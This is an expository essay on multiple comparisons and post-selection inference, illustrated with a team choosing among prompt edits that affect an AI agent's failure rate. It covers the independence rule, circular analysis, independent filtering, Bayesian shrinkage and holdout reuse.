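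Neyman's idea is closely related to Cox and Reid's. In their 2024 paper, Battey and Reid write the Neyman-orthogonal equation for ψ as the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ψ, minus a multiple of its derivative with respect to λ. When ψ and λ are orthogonal parameters, that multiple is zero and the equation is the same as the ordinary one.

For a safety team, the biggest practical difference may be the kind of outcome each method can handle. Battey and Reid's method relies on a linear equation, and they say it is unclear how far it extends to other models. Their first calculations for logistic regression, the standard model for outcomes such as pass or fail, ran into difficulties. *Post-Selection Inference for Generalized Linear Models with Many Controls* (2013) uses Neyman orthogonality for the family of models that includes logistic regression. Its method tolerates moderate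 mistakes in choosing controls, which are unavoidable when some coefficients are close to zero. The researcher can use the data to choose the controls, but still has to name the candidate cause without looking at the outcomes.

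## When can the same data choose the candidate without any adjustment?

Battey and Reid's guarantee covers one coefficient at a time, but a team searching for the strongest cause compares all of them. Leakage between features would make the effect of that comparison harder to isolate, so it helps to start with a design without it.

### A perfectly orthogonal search

Suppose the team tests its 100 prompt edits together instead of one at a time. It makes 1,600 runs, each with a different mix of edits, so that every edit appears in 800 runs and every pair appears together in exactly 400. Each edit's column is +½ for runs without the edit and −½ for runs with it, so any two columns are orthogonal. Battey and Reid's formula therefore gives weights proportional to the edit's own column, and the estimate is the failure rate in the 800 runs without the edit minus the rate in the 800 runs with it.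 If the edits' effects are additive, the effects of the other 99 edits cancel exactly. The standard error is √(0.25/800 + 0.25/800), or 2.5 points, the same as in the original search, which took 40,000 runs.

Each of the 100 intervals covers its own edit's true effect 95% of the time. But if no edit has any effect and the team reports the edit with the largest estimate, that edit's interval contains zero only about 8% of the time, just as in the original search.

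Orthogonal columns make the errors of the estimates independent, which makes coverage worse than in some non-orthogonal designs. If the team had instead compared all 100 edits with one shared baseline of 400 runs, the errors of any two estimates would have a correlation of 0.5, and the winner's interval would contain zero about 60% of the time. The winner's estimate would still be 6.3 points too high on average, but the intervals would be wider.

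Berk and colleagues write that "a difference in adjustment implies a difference in parameters". Orthogonal columns remove this problem because an edit's coefficient is the same whichever other edits are in the equation, so the team can't change its meaning by choosing controls. But the team can still choose which of the 100 coefficients to headline, which is why Berk and colleagues' multiplier for 20 orthogonal features is 3.02 and not 1.96.

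In *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2021), a report on a large immunisation experiment, the regressors are always orthogonal, so the estimates have a valid interpretation even if the selection step picks the wrong model. The researchers still adjust for the winner's curse when they estimate the effect of the best policy.

Zhao, Small and Ertefaie (2017), in *Selective inference for effect modification via the lasso*, do the same with observational data. To find which characteristics of people change the effect of a treatment, they first removed the nuisance parameters, much as the double lasso does. They then used a lasso to pick characteristics and adjusted the intervals for that choice. In a study of how being overweight affects inflammation, the lasso picked gender, age, stroke and gout, but stroke and gout were no longer significant after the adjustment.

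### Large estimates and leftover bias

When the columns are only nearly orthogonal, a team that picks the largest estimate also tends to pick a feature with a large leftover bias. Battey and Reid point out that their weights keep only the total leakage small. The bias is larger for features that get more of their leakage from features with real effects.

In their simulation with 70 observations and 2,450 weakly correlated features, the typical bias is about two standard errors. The largest estimate among the 2,445 useless features would average about 1.0, as large as each of the five real effects. Roughly four-fifths of that is leakage and the rest is luck. Collecting new scores for the same table of features would remove the luck but not the leakage.

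### What Battey and Reid can fairly claim

Battey and Reid themselves apply a Bonferroni-type correction in their gene example, where several intervals have to be right together. If a share *q* of the intervals have coverage below 1 − *u*, and *s* features have real effects, the chance that all *s* intervals are right is at least about

((1 − *q*)(1 − *u*))^*s*.

With *q* = 0.0049, *u* = 0.01 and *s* = 5, this is 92.8%. Multiplying by 0.99 for the F-test gives the 91.9% they report. Their argument applies more strongly to a team that reports the largest of 2,000 estimates, because that choice depends on all 2,000.

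Their claim is right if selection means only deciding which features enter the equation, as the lasso does. Their method involves no such decision. In the example in Reid and colleagues' slides, it produces an interval for each of the 2,250 coefficients and does not single out the largest. A biologist who already cares about one gene can rely on that gene's interval, apart from the leftover bias.

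"No adjustment for selection" applies when a reader looks up a particular coefficient, but not when they search the list for the largest one. The slides' phrase "no adjustment for multiplicity" needs the same qualification.

### The independence rule

The difference between these two readers follows from the general rule that the unadjusted interval for a candidate is valid if selecting that candidate is independent of the error in its estimate.

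To prove this, write the estimate as θ + ε, where θ is the candidate's true effect and ε is the error, and let *e* be the standard error. The interval contains θ exactly when ε lies between −1.96*e* and 1.96*e*, which happens in 95% of repetitions. If selection is independent of ε, then ε has the same distribution in the repetitions where the team selects this candidate as it has overall. Therefore

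P(interval contains θ | candidate selected) = P(|ε| ≤ 1.96*e* | candidate selected) = P(|ε| ≤ 1.96*e*) = 0.95.

This is conditional coverage, and if the rule holds for every candidate, unconditional coverage follows. Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor explain why it makes sense to count only these repetitions in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), the preprint of their 2016 paper. A researcher forms an interval for a coefficient only when the selected model contains that coefficient, so in the other repetitions there is no interval to judge.

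The choice may depend on anything except the chosen candidate's own error, including the errors of the other 99 candidates. If the team must estimate the standard error, the choice must also be independent of that estimate, because a candidate chosen for its small estimated standard error will have an interval that is too short.

A team that picks the largest estimate breaks the rule, because a positive error helps a candidate win. The violation is negligible when one candidate is so far ahead that it would win whatever its error, because the choice then doesn't depend on the error.

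Naming the candidate in advance also satisfies the rule, because the team is then certain to report it. But the team may name the wrong one. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The same laboratory ran two very similar experiments, and in one condition the brain's response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second experiment. A time window fixed from the first experiment would have missed that peak.

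Selection on separate data also satisfies the rule, provided that the two sets of data have independent errors. A 2026 brain-imaging study, *EBA-related body-preferring responses in the occipitotemporal cortex measured with functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, shows how researchers do this without giving up half their data. The researchers measured how strongly 60 people's brains responded to pictures of bodies, compared with objects and hands, at several places on the scalp. For each person, they picked the place where the other 59 responded most strongly to bodies, and then took that person's measurements there. No one's own luck affected where the researchers measured them. (The 60 results are not quite independent of one another, because each person helps choose the place for everyone else.)

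The test data has to be kept out of every step of the choice. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), tried to tell from brain scans which of two tasks people were doing and what kind of object they were looking at. They trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half, but had used all the scans to choose which brain locations to include. The classifier was over 90% accurate on both questions, and it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the locations without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object.

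They also warn against splitting alternate images from one continuous recording between the halves, because neighbouring images share noise. Assigning each whole recording to one half or the other is safer.

### Filtering candidates before the comparison

A team can also drop candidates using information unrelated to the noise in the scores. With 2,000 logged features, it might drop every feature that takes the same value in 99% of runs. This filter doesn't use the scores, so if their noise is unrelated to the features, the interval for each remaining feature keeps its 95% coverage. If 50 features remain and the team reports the one with the largest estimate, it still has to correct for that choice, but only for 50 candidates, which lowers the Bonferroni multiplier from 4.21 to 3.29.

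Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, studied a filter that does use the outcomes. They measured the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 with a particular mutation and 42 without known chromosomal abnormalities, and looked for genes whose activity differed between the groups. They first dropped the genes whose activity varied least across all 79 patients, ignoring which group each patient was in. They then tested the remaining genes and corrected for the number of tests. This produced up to 50% more discoveries than testing every gene, whereas dropping half the genes at random lost about half the discoveries. A safety team could similarly drop a model's internal features whose activity hardly varies across runs before comparing failed runs with successful ones.

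If a gene's activity does not differ between the groups, and its measurements are independent and follow the same bell curve, its overall variance is independent of the *t*-statistic (the difference between the groups divided by its estimated standard error). Passing the variance filter therefore does not change the gene's chance of giving a false positive.

Ignoring the group labels is not always enough. Bourgon and colleagues describe a filter that sorts the patients into two clusters by their overall gene activity and keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If many genes differ between the groups, the clusters will probably match the groups, and the filter will be effectively the same as the test. The variance filter also fails with limma, a popular method that uses information from the other genes to improve each gene's estimated standard error. The filter removes many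 genes with low variance, which distorts limma's estimate of the typical variance and leads to too many false positives.

van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, give a general condition for the multiple-testing correction to remain accurate. The filter has to remove genes with no real difference at the same rate across the whole range of p-values.

### Why a valid test can come with a misleading interval

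The independence that makes Bourgon and colleagues' tests valid holds only for genes with no effect. That is enough for a test of no effect, because a false positive can happen only when there is no effect. But an interval has to contain the true value whatever that value is, so the independence would have to hold for every possible effect.

For genes that really differ between the groups, passing the variance filter is correlated with the estimated difference. A gene's overall variance includes the difference between the groups, so such a gene is more likely to pass when chance exaggerates that difference. Bourgon and colleagues want this correlation, because a filter can increase the number of true discoveries only if it tends to keep the genes that really differ. But it also biases the estimates for those genes.

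A comparison of three patients from each group shows how strong this effect can be. Removing the half of the genes with the lowest variance and testing the rest was roughly equivalent to testing every gene but accepting only those with a p-value below 0.01 and an observed change of at least 1.35-fold. A gene whose activity truly changes 1.2-fold would then hardly ever be discovered with an accurate estimate of that change.

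With a stricter filter, the ordinary 95% interval can keep its coverage for genes with no effect but lose some of it for genes with a real effect. Suppose there are again three patients per group, and the filter passes only 1% of the genes with no effect. Among those that pass, the interval still contains zero exactly 95% of the time. A gene with a true effect of 2 standard errors passes about 12% of the time. When it does, its estimate averages 3.4 standard errors, and its interval contains the true value about 89% of the time.

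A team that uses such a filter can therefore trust a test of whether a feature differs between failed and successful runs, if it corrects for the number of features tested. But it needs fresh runs or a conditional interval to trust the estimated size of the difference.

### Choosing by a sum and testing a difference

The independence rule comes up constantly in brain imaging, where a scan typically covers around 100,000 small locations and researchers often use the same data to choose a region and to measure an effect there. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one reported result was not independent of how the researchers had chosen the data. Another 20 did not give enough information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of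 all 57 papers were wrong.

In one simulation, a region was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. The analysis located the region by searching for places with higher activity under A than under D, correcting properly for the number of places. A one-sided test at the 5% level then found more activity under A than under B in that region in 20 of 100 runs, because places where noise had raised the measurements under A were more likely to be included.

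A common remedy is to choose the region by the sum A + B and test the difference A − B. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because their pairwise products add to zero, but this does not guarantee that the errors in the sum and the difference are independent.

The same issue arises if a safety team has one edit and 100 tasks and wants to report the edit's effect on the task where the agent fails most. For each task, let A be the measured failure rate without the edit and B the rate with it, and let *a* and *b* be the errors in these rates. The team picks the task with the largest A + B and reports A − B. The covariance of the two errors is

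Cov(*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) − Var(*b*).

If the errors are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so the choice is safe exactly when A and B are equally precise. Any correlation between *a* and *b* cancels out. The table assumes that the intervals use the correct standard errors and that the 100 tasks have identical true failure rates, so luck alone decides which task comes first.

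| Runs on each task | True effect of the edit | Average error in the reported effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 without the edit, 400 with it | None | 0 | 95% |
| 400 without, 100 with | None | −8.4 points | 71% |
| 400 without, 400 with, but the latter share 20 starting setups | None | −6.0 points | 80% |
| 400 without, 400 with | Cuts failures from 50% to 10% | +3.4 points | 81% |

In the second row, the design is unbalanced. The failure rate with the edit is noisier because it comes from fewer runs, so a task tends to rank first when that rate happens to be too high. The useless edit then appears to raise failures by 8.4 points. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the general condition for an ordinary regression with independent errors of equal variance. If X is the table that records which condition each measurement belongs to, and *c* and *d* are the weights for choosing and testing,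 the requirement is

*c*′(X′X)⁻¹*d* = 0

and not merely *c*′*d* = 0.

Bowman and colleagues show that the team can fix the unbalanced case by ranking tasks by total failures divided by total runs, instead of by the sum of the two failure rates. With 400 and 100 runs, this pooled rate gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The variances of A and B are 6.25 and 25 (in squared percentage points), so the covariance between the pooled rate and A − B is 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 25 = 0. The errors are independent even though the weights (0.8, 0.2) and (1, −1) are not orthogonal, so orthogonal weights are neither sufficient nor necessary for independence.

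The third row shows the effect of correlated noise. The 400 runs with the edit use only 20 starting setups of the task, with 20 runs each, while each of the 400 runs without the edit has its own setup. If two runs from the same setup have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of B is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times that of A. In brain scans, measurements taken close together in time are correlated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small in many scanning studies, but advise researchers to check. Bowman and colleagues' simulations suggest that their pooled average also avoids bias when noise is correlated over time. The pooled average would not help in the third row, because it is equivalent to the simple average when the numbers of runs are equal.

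The last row matters most for a team that counts failures. The design is balanced and the runs are independent, but the precision of a failure rate depends on the rate itself. A rate of 50% is noisier than a rate of 10%, so once the edit works, A is less precise than B and the choice favours tasks where A is too high. The choice is again independent of the estimated effect only when the edit has no effect, so the test remains valid but the interval may not. No fixed weights solve this, because the right weights depend on the unknown failure rates. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the task with one set of runs and measuring the effect with another.

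Even in the first row, the edit's effect is safe to report but the failure rates A and B are not. Both are about 4.4 points too high on average for the selected task, and the errors cancel only in the difference. The same limit applies in research on replay, in which the brain runs through a sequence of earlier experiences forwards or backwards. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* describes choosing the replay speeds to analyse by averaging forward and backward replay. Researchers can then compare the two directions without bias, but they cannot use the same data to test whether forward replay, or backward replay, occurs at those speeds.

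## Do Bayesian or one-hypothesis-at-a-time arguments make correction unnecessary?

A team that reports its largest estimate breaks the independence rule, and the methods described so far all correct for that. Some epidemiologists, psychologists and Bayesian statisticians disagree that breaking the rule is a reason to correct. Their arguments differ, and not all of them support reporting edit X's 10 points with the unadjusted interval of 5.1 to 14.9.

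### Rothman's case against routine adjustment

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case against correction in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He starts from the trade-off that any adjustment preventing false alarms also hides real effects. Suppose an edit truly lowers failures by 7.5 points, or three standard errors. The unadjusted interval for that reduction lies above zero in 85% of studies, but the Bonferroni interval for a search of 100 edits does so in only 32%.

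Rothman then argues that routine adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis", which makes chance the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. Empirical research assumes the opposite, that nature follows regular laws. According to *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020), Rothman also attacks the assumption that nobody would want to investigate something chance could have caused. He thinks scientists should "grasp at every opportunity" to understand unusual findings, and accept that some will mislead them. He concludes that researchers who study nature rather than random numbers will make fewer errors of interpretation if they don't adjust.

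The trade-off is real, but adjustment doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis. Andrew Frane points out in reply to Rothman that a Bonferroni correction limits false positives even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. The winner's curse can also occur when no null hypothesis is true. If the true effects of the 100 edits follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, practically every edit has some effect, but the winner's unadjusted 95% interval contains its true effect only about 60% of the time.

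Rothman's point about trial and error is stronger, though it depends on the consequences of a false lead. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent roughly two decades testing individual genes they suspected of causing complex diseases, but could replicate few of the findings. When studies began to test millions of genetic variants at once, the field adopted a Bonferroni-based threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, and hardly anyone now objects to it. A safety team can check a lead more easily, with 400 more runs, so it doesn't need a strict threshold to decide which edits to rerun. But this argument only concerns what to investigate next, and doesn't support the figure of 10 points.

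### Rubin's argument about individual hypotheses

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that whether an adjustment is needed depends on the claim being made. In a summary of his 2021 paper *When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing*, he uses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean and find a link between green ones and acne. The scientists need an adjustment to claim that at least one colour causes acne, because a significant result for any of the 20 would have been enough. Rubin argues that they don't need one to claim that green jelly beans cause acne, because only one test bears on that claim.

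Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that an error rate belongs to a particular inference. A researcher who tests a true null hypothesis once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, even if they also test millions of other hypotheses. Those other tests do raise the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the whole set. But Rubin considers that rate relevant only to a claim about the whole set, so a researcher who adjusts for it and then makes only individual claims loses statistical power unnecessarily.

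Rubin gives the example of a study that compared two ways of scheduling study topics. The researchers tested for a difference in what students expected to learn (p = 0.003) and in what they did learn (p = 0.048). Because they had lowered their significance threshold to 0.025, they called the second difference non-significant, although they never made a joint claim about the two outcomes. Such adjustments are common. Rubin cites García-Pérez, who reviewed 109 articles that corrected for multiple tests and found that all of them interpreted each test individually.

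Rubin is right about edit 37 if the team would have reported it whatever the result. But if the team reports the winner, then whenever the largest of the 100 estimates is significant, it will claim that its strongest edit lowers failures. The largest is significant exactly when at least one of them is, so by Rubin's own rule the claim needs an adjustment. Naming the winning edit doesn't change this, because if a different edit had won, the team would have named that one.

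Jelle Goeman (2022) raised other objections in a review of Rubin's paper. One is that the familywise error rate, by definition, covers any false positive under any mixture of true and false hypotheses. With 20 jelly bean colours and no adjustment, the rate is 64% if no colour causes acne and still 60% if two of them do. Goeman also objects that, on Rubin's account, a researcher could claim from an unadjusted test that teal jelly beans cause acne but could not conclude that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first.

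X doesn't have this problem, because its Bonferroni interval also excludes zero. An edit with an estimate of 6 points would have it. Its unadjusted p-value would be 0.016, so the team could say that this edit works but not that at least one edit works.

Goeman allows that unadjusted tests might be defensible if researchers presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis, but the researchers in the cartoon single out the result for green jelly beans.

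### Evidence that depends on intentions

Critics of adjustment make a better argument when they question which tests to adjust for. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug study that compared patients on ten characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for a measure of how well patients could function, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. Suppose a second research group works only on that measure and asks for the data. It runs one test, so it can report the same result as significant. But if the first group had offered the data because the result looked striking, the correction would seem necessary again.

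They also show that the problem can arise with a single test. A scientist measures 100 subjects and gets a result 2.1 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. If the scientist had planned to measure another 100 subjects after a non-significant result, the correct threshold would have been 2.18, and the same result would not be significant, even though the scientist never measured the second 100.

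Pawitan and Sjölander trace these puzzles to the p-value being used both as a measure of the evidence in one dataset and as an error rate over imagined repetitions. Intentions matter only for the error rate, because they determine what a repetition would look like. Bayesian statistics doesn't use imagined repetitions.

### The Bayesian argument and Dawid's paradox

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible effect before the data. Bayes' theorem combines it with the probability of the data under each effect to produce a posterior distribution. Let *D* stand for the estimates of all 100 edits and *W* for the fact that X came first. Anyone who knows *D* can see that X came first, so *W* adds no information:

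p(μ | *D*, *W*) = p(μ | *D*),

where μ is X's true effect. The posterior is therefore the same whether the team named X in advance or noticed it afterwards.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, agrees that the Bayesian reasoning is perfectly logical but calls it a paradox because it conflicts with the intuition that the largest of many estimates deserves more suspicion.

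Suspicion can enter through the prior instead. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *s*, and *e* is the standard error of an estimate, the posterior for an edit is also a bell curve. Its mean is

estimate × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²),

and its standard deviation is *s* × *e* / √(*s*² + *e*²). With *s* and *e* both 2.5 points, X's estimate shrinks from 10 points to 5. The posterior standard deviation is 1.77, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5. Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse is the average amount of this shrinkage for a winner.

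| Assumed spread of true effects | X's shrunken estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 | −0.4 to 3.2 |
| 2.5 points | 5.0 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| 5 points | 8.0 | 3.6 to 12.4 |
| 10 points | 9.4 | 4.7 to 14.2 |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | 10.0 | 5.1 to 14.9 |

A flat prior treats effects of every size as equally plausible, so the estimates don't shrink and the Bayesian interval is the same as the unadjusted one. So although a Bayesian need not correct for selection, whether the winner's curse goes away depends on the prior.

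When Senn (2013) returned to the subject in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid commented that selection can make a Bayesian answer enormously more sensitive to the prior. In the running example, suppose the true spread is 2.5 points but the team uses a flat prior. Coverage is still 95% for an edit named in advance, but for the winner it is the 60% given earlier. With the right prior, it would be 95% for both.

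### Why the other 99 edits drop out

The table doesn't include the number of edits or the runner-up, so X's interval is the same in cases A and B. The runner-up matters only when the team compares the two edits. The posterior probability that X is the better edit is 58% in case A and 84% in case B.

Senn demonstrated the point with simulated experiments on ten drugs each, in which the errors had four times the variance of the true effects. In theory, a drug's true effect then averages one fifth of its observed effect. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 experiments and the apparent best drug in another 500. The estimated fractions were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the apparent best drugs.

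He explains that anyone who fully specifies a prior already claims to know how the true effects of all possible drugs are distributed, and the other nine drugs are only a tiny sample of those drugs. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves", even when they are vague about any single effect. Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, warns that it is hard to learn from data under priors that make many parameters independent.

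Even then, a Bayesian can't ignore every kind of selection. Senn imagines someone who takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports the group with the highest mean. All ten groups carry information about the same effect, so the analyst has to account for the selection. A team that ran X in ten batches and reported the best batch would have to do the same.

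Senn adds a level to the prior so that the other candidates' results affect each estimate. Chemists often test related compounds together, so he supposes that each class of compounds has its own unknown average and that the compounds vary around it. The same could be true of prompt edits that all reword one instruction. Suppose that half of the variance in true effects lies between families of edits and half within them, and that all 100 edits belong to one family. X's estimate of 10 points would then shrink to 3.4 if the other 99 estimates averaged zero, to 5.0 if they averaged 2.5, and to 6.6 if they averaged 5.

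The other estimates now count as evidence, but X's rank still doesn't. If X were in the middle of the list, with the same estimate and the same average for the other edits, its estimate would shrink by the same amount. Senn finds it disturbing that the split of variation between and within families makes no difference when the team studies one edit but can be crucial when it studies two, at which point the data may provide little information about the split.

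### When selection does change the posterior

García Rasines and Young list a 2012 paper by Daniel Yekutieli among recent challenges to Dawid's position. Yekutieli treats the unselected results as missing data, so the right posterior depends on how those results arose.

If every search draws new edits with new true effects, the true effects average 5 among all the edits that win with an estimate of 10, and the ordinary posterior is correct. But if X's true effect was drawn once and is fixed, and readers hear about X only when a study ranks it first, small effects should get more weight than the ordinary posterior gives them. This is because readers hear about an edit with a small effect only when its estimate is high. Yekutieli's correction divides the probability of the data under each possible effect by the probability that an edit with that effect is selected. He applies it to fixed effects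 and to priors meant to be uninformative.

If the team keeps the prior with a spread of 2.5 points and holds the other 99 estimates fixed, as it did for the conditional interval, this correction lowers X's posterior mean from 5 points to 3.4 in case B and to 0.3 in case A, which is close to the prior mean.

The first picture seems closer to a team that searches for a new edit whenever an agent fails. But it justifies the ordinary posterior only if the prior describes the true effects of the edits such teams try. A flat prior can't meet this condition, because no real collection of edits has effects spread evenly over every possible size.

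### Learning the spread from all the candidates

A team rarely knows the spread of true effects in advance, but it can estimate that spread from the 100 estimates. In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima recommend doing this with a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the effects. This model pulls every estimate towards the common average, whereas a Bonferroni correction leaves X at 10 points and widens its interval.

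As a result, one edit needs a larger lead over another to be judged stronger. With independent estimates and a known spread, the required lead is the usual 6.9 points multiplied by √(1 + *e*²/*s*²), or 9.8 points when *s* equals *e*. It grows without limit as the true effects become more alike, which is also when the winner's curse is worst.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data and then use it as if it were known. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the noise. If the 100 estimates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, their variance is 12.25. Subtracting 6.25 for noise leaves 6, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the estimate for X shrinks to 4.9.

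The spread is uncertain too. With 100 edits, a 95% interval for it would allow X's shrunken effect to be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.2 points, before counting any other uncertainty about X. With only ten edits, the same data could not rule out a spread of zero. Treating the spread as known makes the interval for X's effect too narrow. A full multilevel model avoids this by averaging over the plausible spreads.

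Bradley Efron's 2011 paper on Tweedie's formula shows how to shrink an estimate without first choosing a shape for the prior. If *f* is the density of the estimates across candidates, the expected true effect behind an estimate *x* is

*x* + *e*² × (slope of log *f* at *x*).

When the estimates follow a bell curve with variance 12.5, the slope at 10 is −0.8, and the formula gives 10 − 6.25 × 0.8 = 5, as before. For other shapes, the team has to use the data to estimate the slope at the winner's estimate, and there are hardly any other estimates nearby.

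These methods are right on average over candidates, but not necessarily about each one. If the spread is 2.5 points, the interval for an edit with a true effect of 5 points contains that effect only 78% of the time, which is offset by above-average coverage for smaller effects. Bakshi and colleagues note that Hoff and Tokdar (2025) use empirical Bayes estimates to avoid the very wide conditional intervals that arise when the top candidates are nearly tied. Bakshi and colleagues argue that such attempts to restore power either don't aim for conditional coverage or don't control it exactly.

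### When most edits do nothing and a few do a lot

The shape of the prior can matter more than its spread. Suppose 96% of edits have no effect, and the effects of the other 4% follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation across all edits is then 2 points. A team that looked only at the variance of its estimates would fit a single bell curve with that standard deviation and shrink every estimate by 61%.

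| Edit's estimate | Shrunken estimate, single bell curve | Probability that the edit works, true mixture | Average true effect, true mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.2 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 6.3 points | 2.5 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 10 points | 3.9 | 95% | 8.9 |
| 20 points | 7.8 | over 99.9% | 18.8 |

The single bell curve leaves too much of the estimated effect for edits that did well by chance and removes most of it for edits that work. An edit with an estimate of 20 points would get an interval of 4.7 to 10.9, far below its likely true effect. A safety team looking for one serious cause among many irrelevant ones could therefore dismiss that cause as a modest contributor.

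A prior that treats useless edits as a separate group fixes this if the team gets the proportions about right. But only four edits in a typical search of 100 would have any effect, and the team can't learn much from four edits about how large such effects tend to be.

### What the team would have to report

By Rothman's argument, the team can present X as a lead worth retesting, with no adjusted threshold, as long as it doesn't present the 10 points as a finding. Pawitan and Sjölander warn that the public may not treat results as provisional in the way scientists do, so the write-up has to state plainly that this result is provisional. By Rubin's argument, the team should publish all 100 intervals with equal prominence and leave X out of the headline.

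A Bayesian team can put X in the headline if it uses the shrunken estimate. It also has to state its prior, say where the prior came from, and show the result under a prior of a different shape. Publishing all 100 estimates lets readers apply their own priors. For X, the bell-curve prior with a spread of 2.5 points gives 5.0 points and the mixture prior gives 8.9, a difference too large to omit.

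Fresh runs narrow the gap between the two priors' estimates. If 400 more runs of X show a 7-point effect, a Bayesian can pool them with the original 400, although pooling would bias an ordinary estimate. The two priors then give estimates of 5.7 and 8.2 points. With 1,600 fresh runs showing the same effect, they give 6.3 and 7.5.

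## What if the candidates are invented during the search?

A Bonferroni correction requires the number of candidates, and a conditional interval requires the rule used to select the strongest one. A team that writes down 100 candidate edits before its first run knows both. But many investigations don't start with a list. Someone reads transcripts of failed runs, suspects a cause, tests it and uses the result to think of another.

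AI agents now invent candidates during the search too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes HYVE, an agent that proposes what one component of a language model does and writes code to test the idea by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the idea, the agent revises it. If every idea in such a loop were false and each test had a 5% chance of passing a false idea, the loop would still accept one within five attempts 23% of the time. A team can correct for that by counting the five tests, but only if each test uses new data rather than the data that suggested the idea.

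### Five tests and a thousand phrases

Suppose a team has logs of 400 runs, half of them failures. An investigator reads all the transcripts, looks for phrases that appear more often in the prompts of failed runs, and tests five of them on the same 400 runs. The investigator uses 2.58, the Bonferroni multiplier for five tests.

No phrase is actually related to the failures. If the investigator could have noticed 100 phrases, and the five include the one most associated with failure in the data, that phrase's interval excludes zero in 39% of studies. With 1,000 such phrases, it does so in 99%. These figures assume that the phrases occur independently of one another. Even if the investigator reads only half the transcripts and then tests the most suspicious phrase on all 400 runs, its interval excludes zero about 35% of the time.

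The investigator would truthfully report running five tests. But different transcripts would have suggested different phrases, and the correction has to allow for those too. Nobody, including the investigator, knows how many there are. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they perform only one analysis.

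Choosing later tests based on earlier results adds to the problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warn in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of analyses an investigator might have run on other data can grow exponentially. If each result is either positive or negative and determines the next test, there are two possible second tests, four possible third tests and sixteen possible fifth tests. Over five rounds, there are 31 possible tests, of which the investigator runs five.

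AI agents make it easy to explore many such paths. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that agents given different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap in the humans' estimates. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), typical research agents keep no record of the comparisons they discard. Even a complete log would omit the tests the agent would have run on other data. Miao and colleagues' Agentic Bootstrap addresses this by having agents sample and log many plausible analyses.

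A team can also test an agent with a placebo. Whenever the agent proposes a prompt edit, the team secretly runs the original prompt instead, so any apparent effect is due to chance. Repeating the whole search this way shows how often the agent would report a cause when no edit has an effect.

### A reserved test set that reveals little

A team that generates new runs for every proposal only needs to count its tests. If a team has only old logs or a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, it can reserve part of this data for testing, but each result from the reserved part may influence the next proposal.

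Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading the results can be. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and gave every record a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for exploration and held out the other half. They kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the exploration half. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves.

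Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the investigator's access to the reserved data. The investigator requests an average, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the exploration and reserved halves give similar averages, the algorithm returns the exploration average, which the investigator could already see. If the two differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the reserved average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. In the experiment with random labels, the accuracy Thresholdout reported stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes did predict the label, the investigator still found a good classifier.

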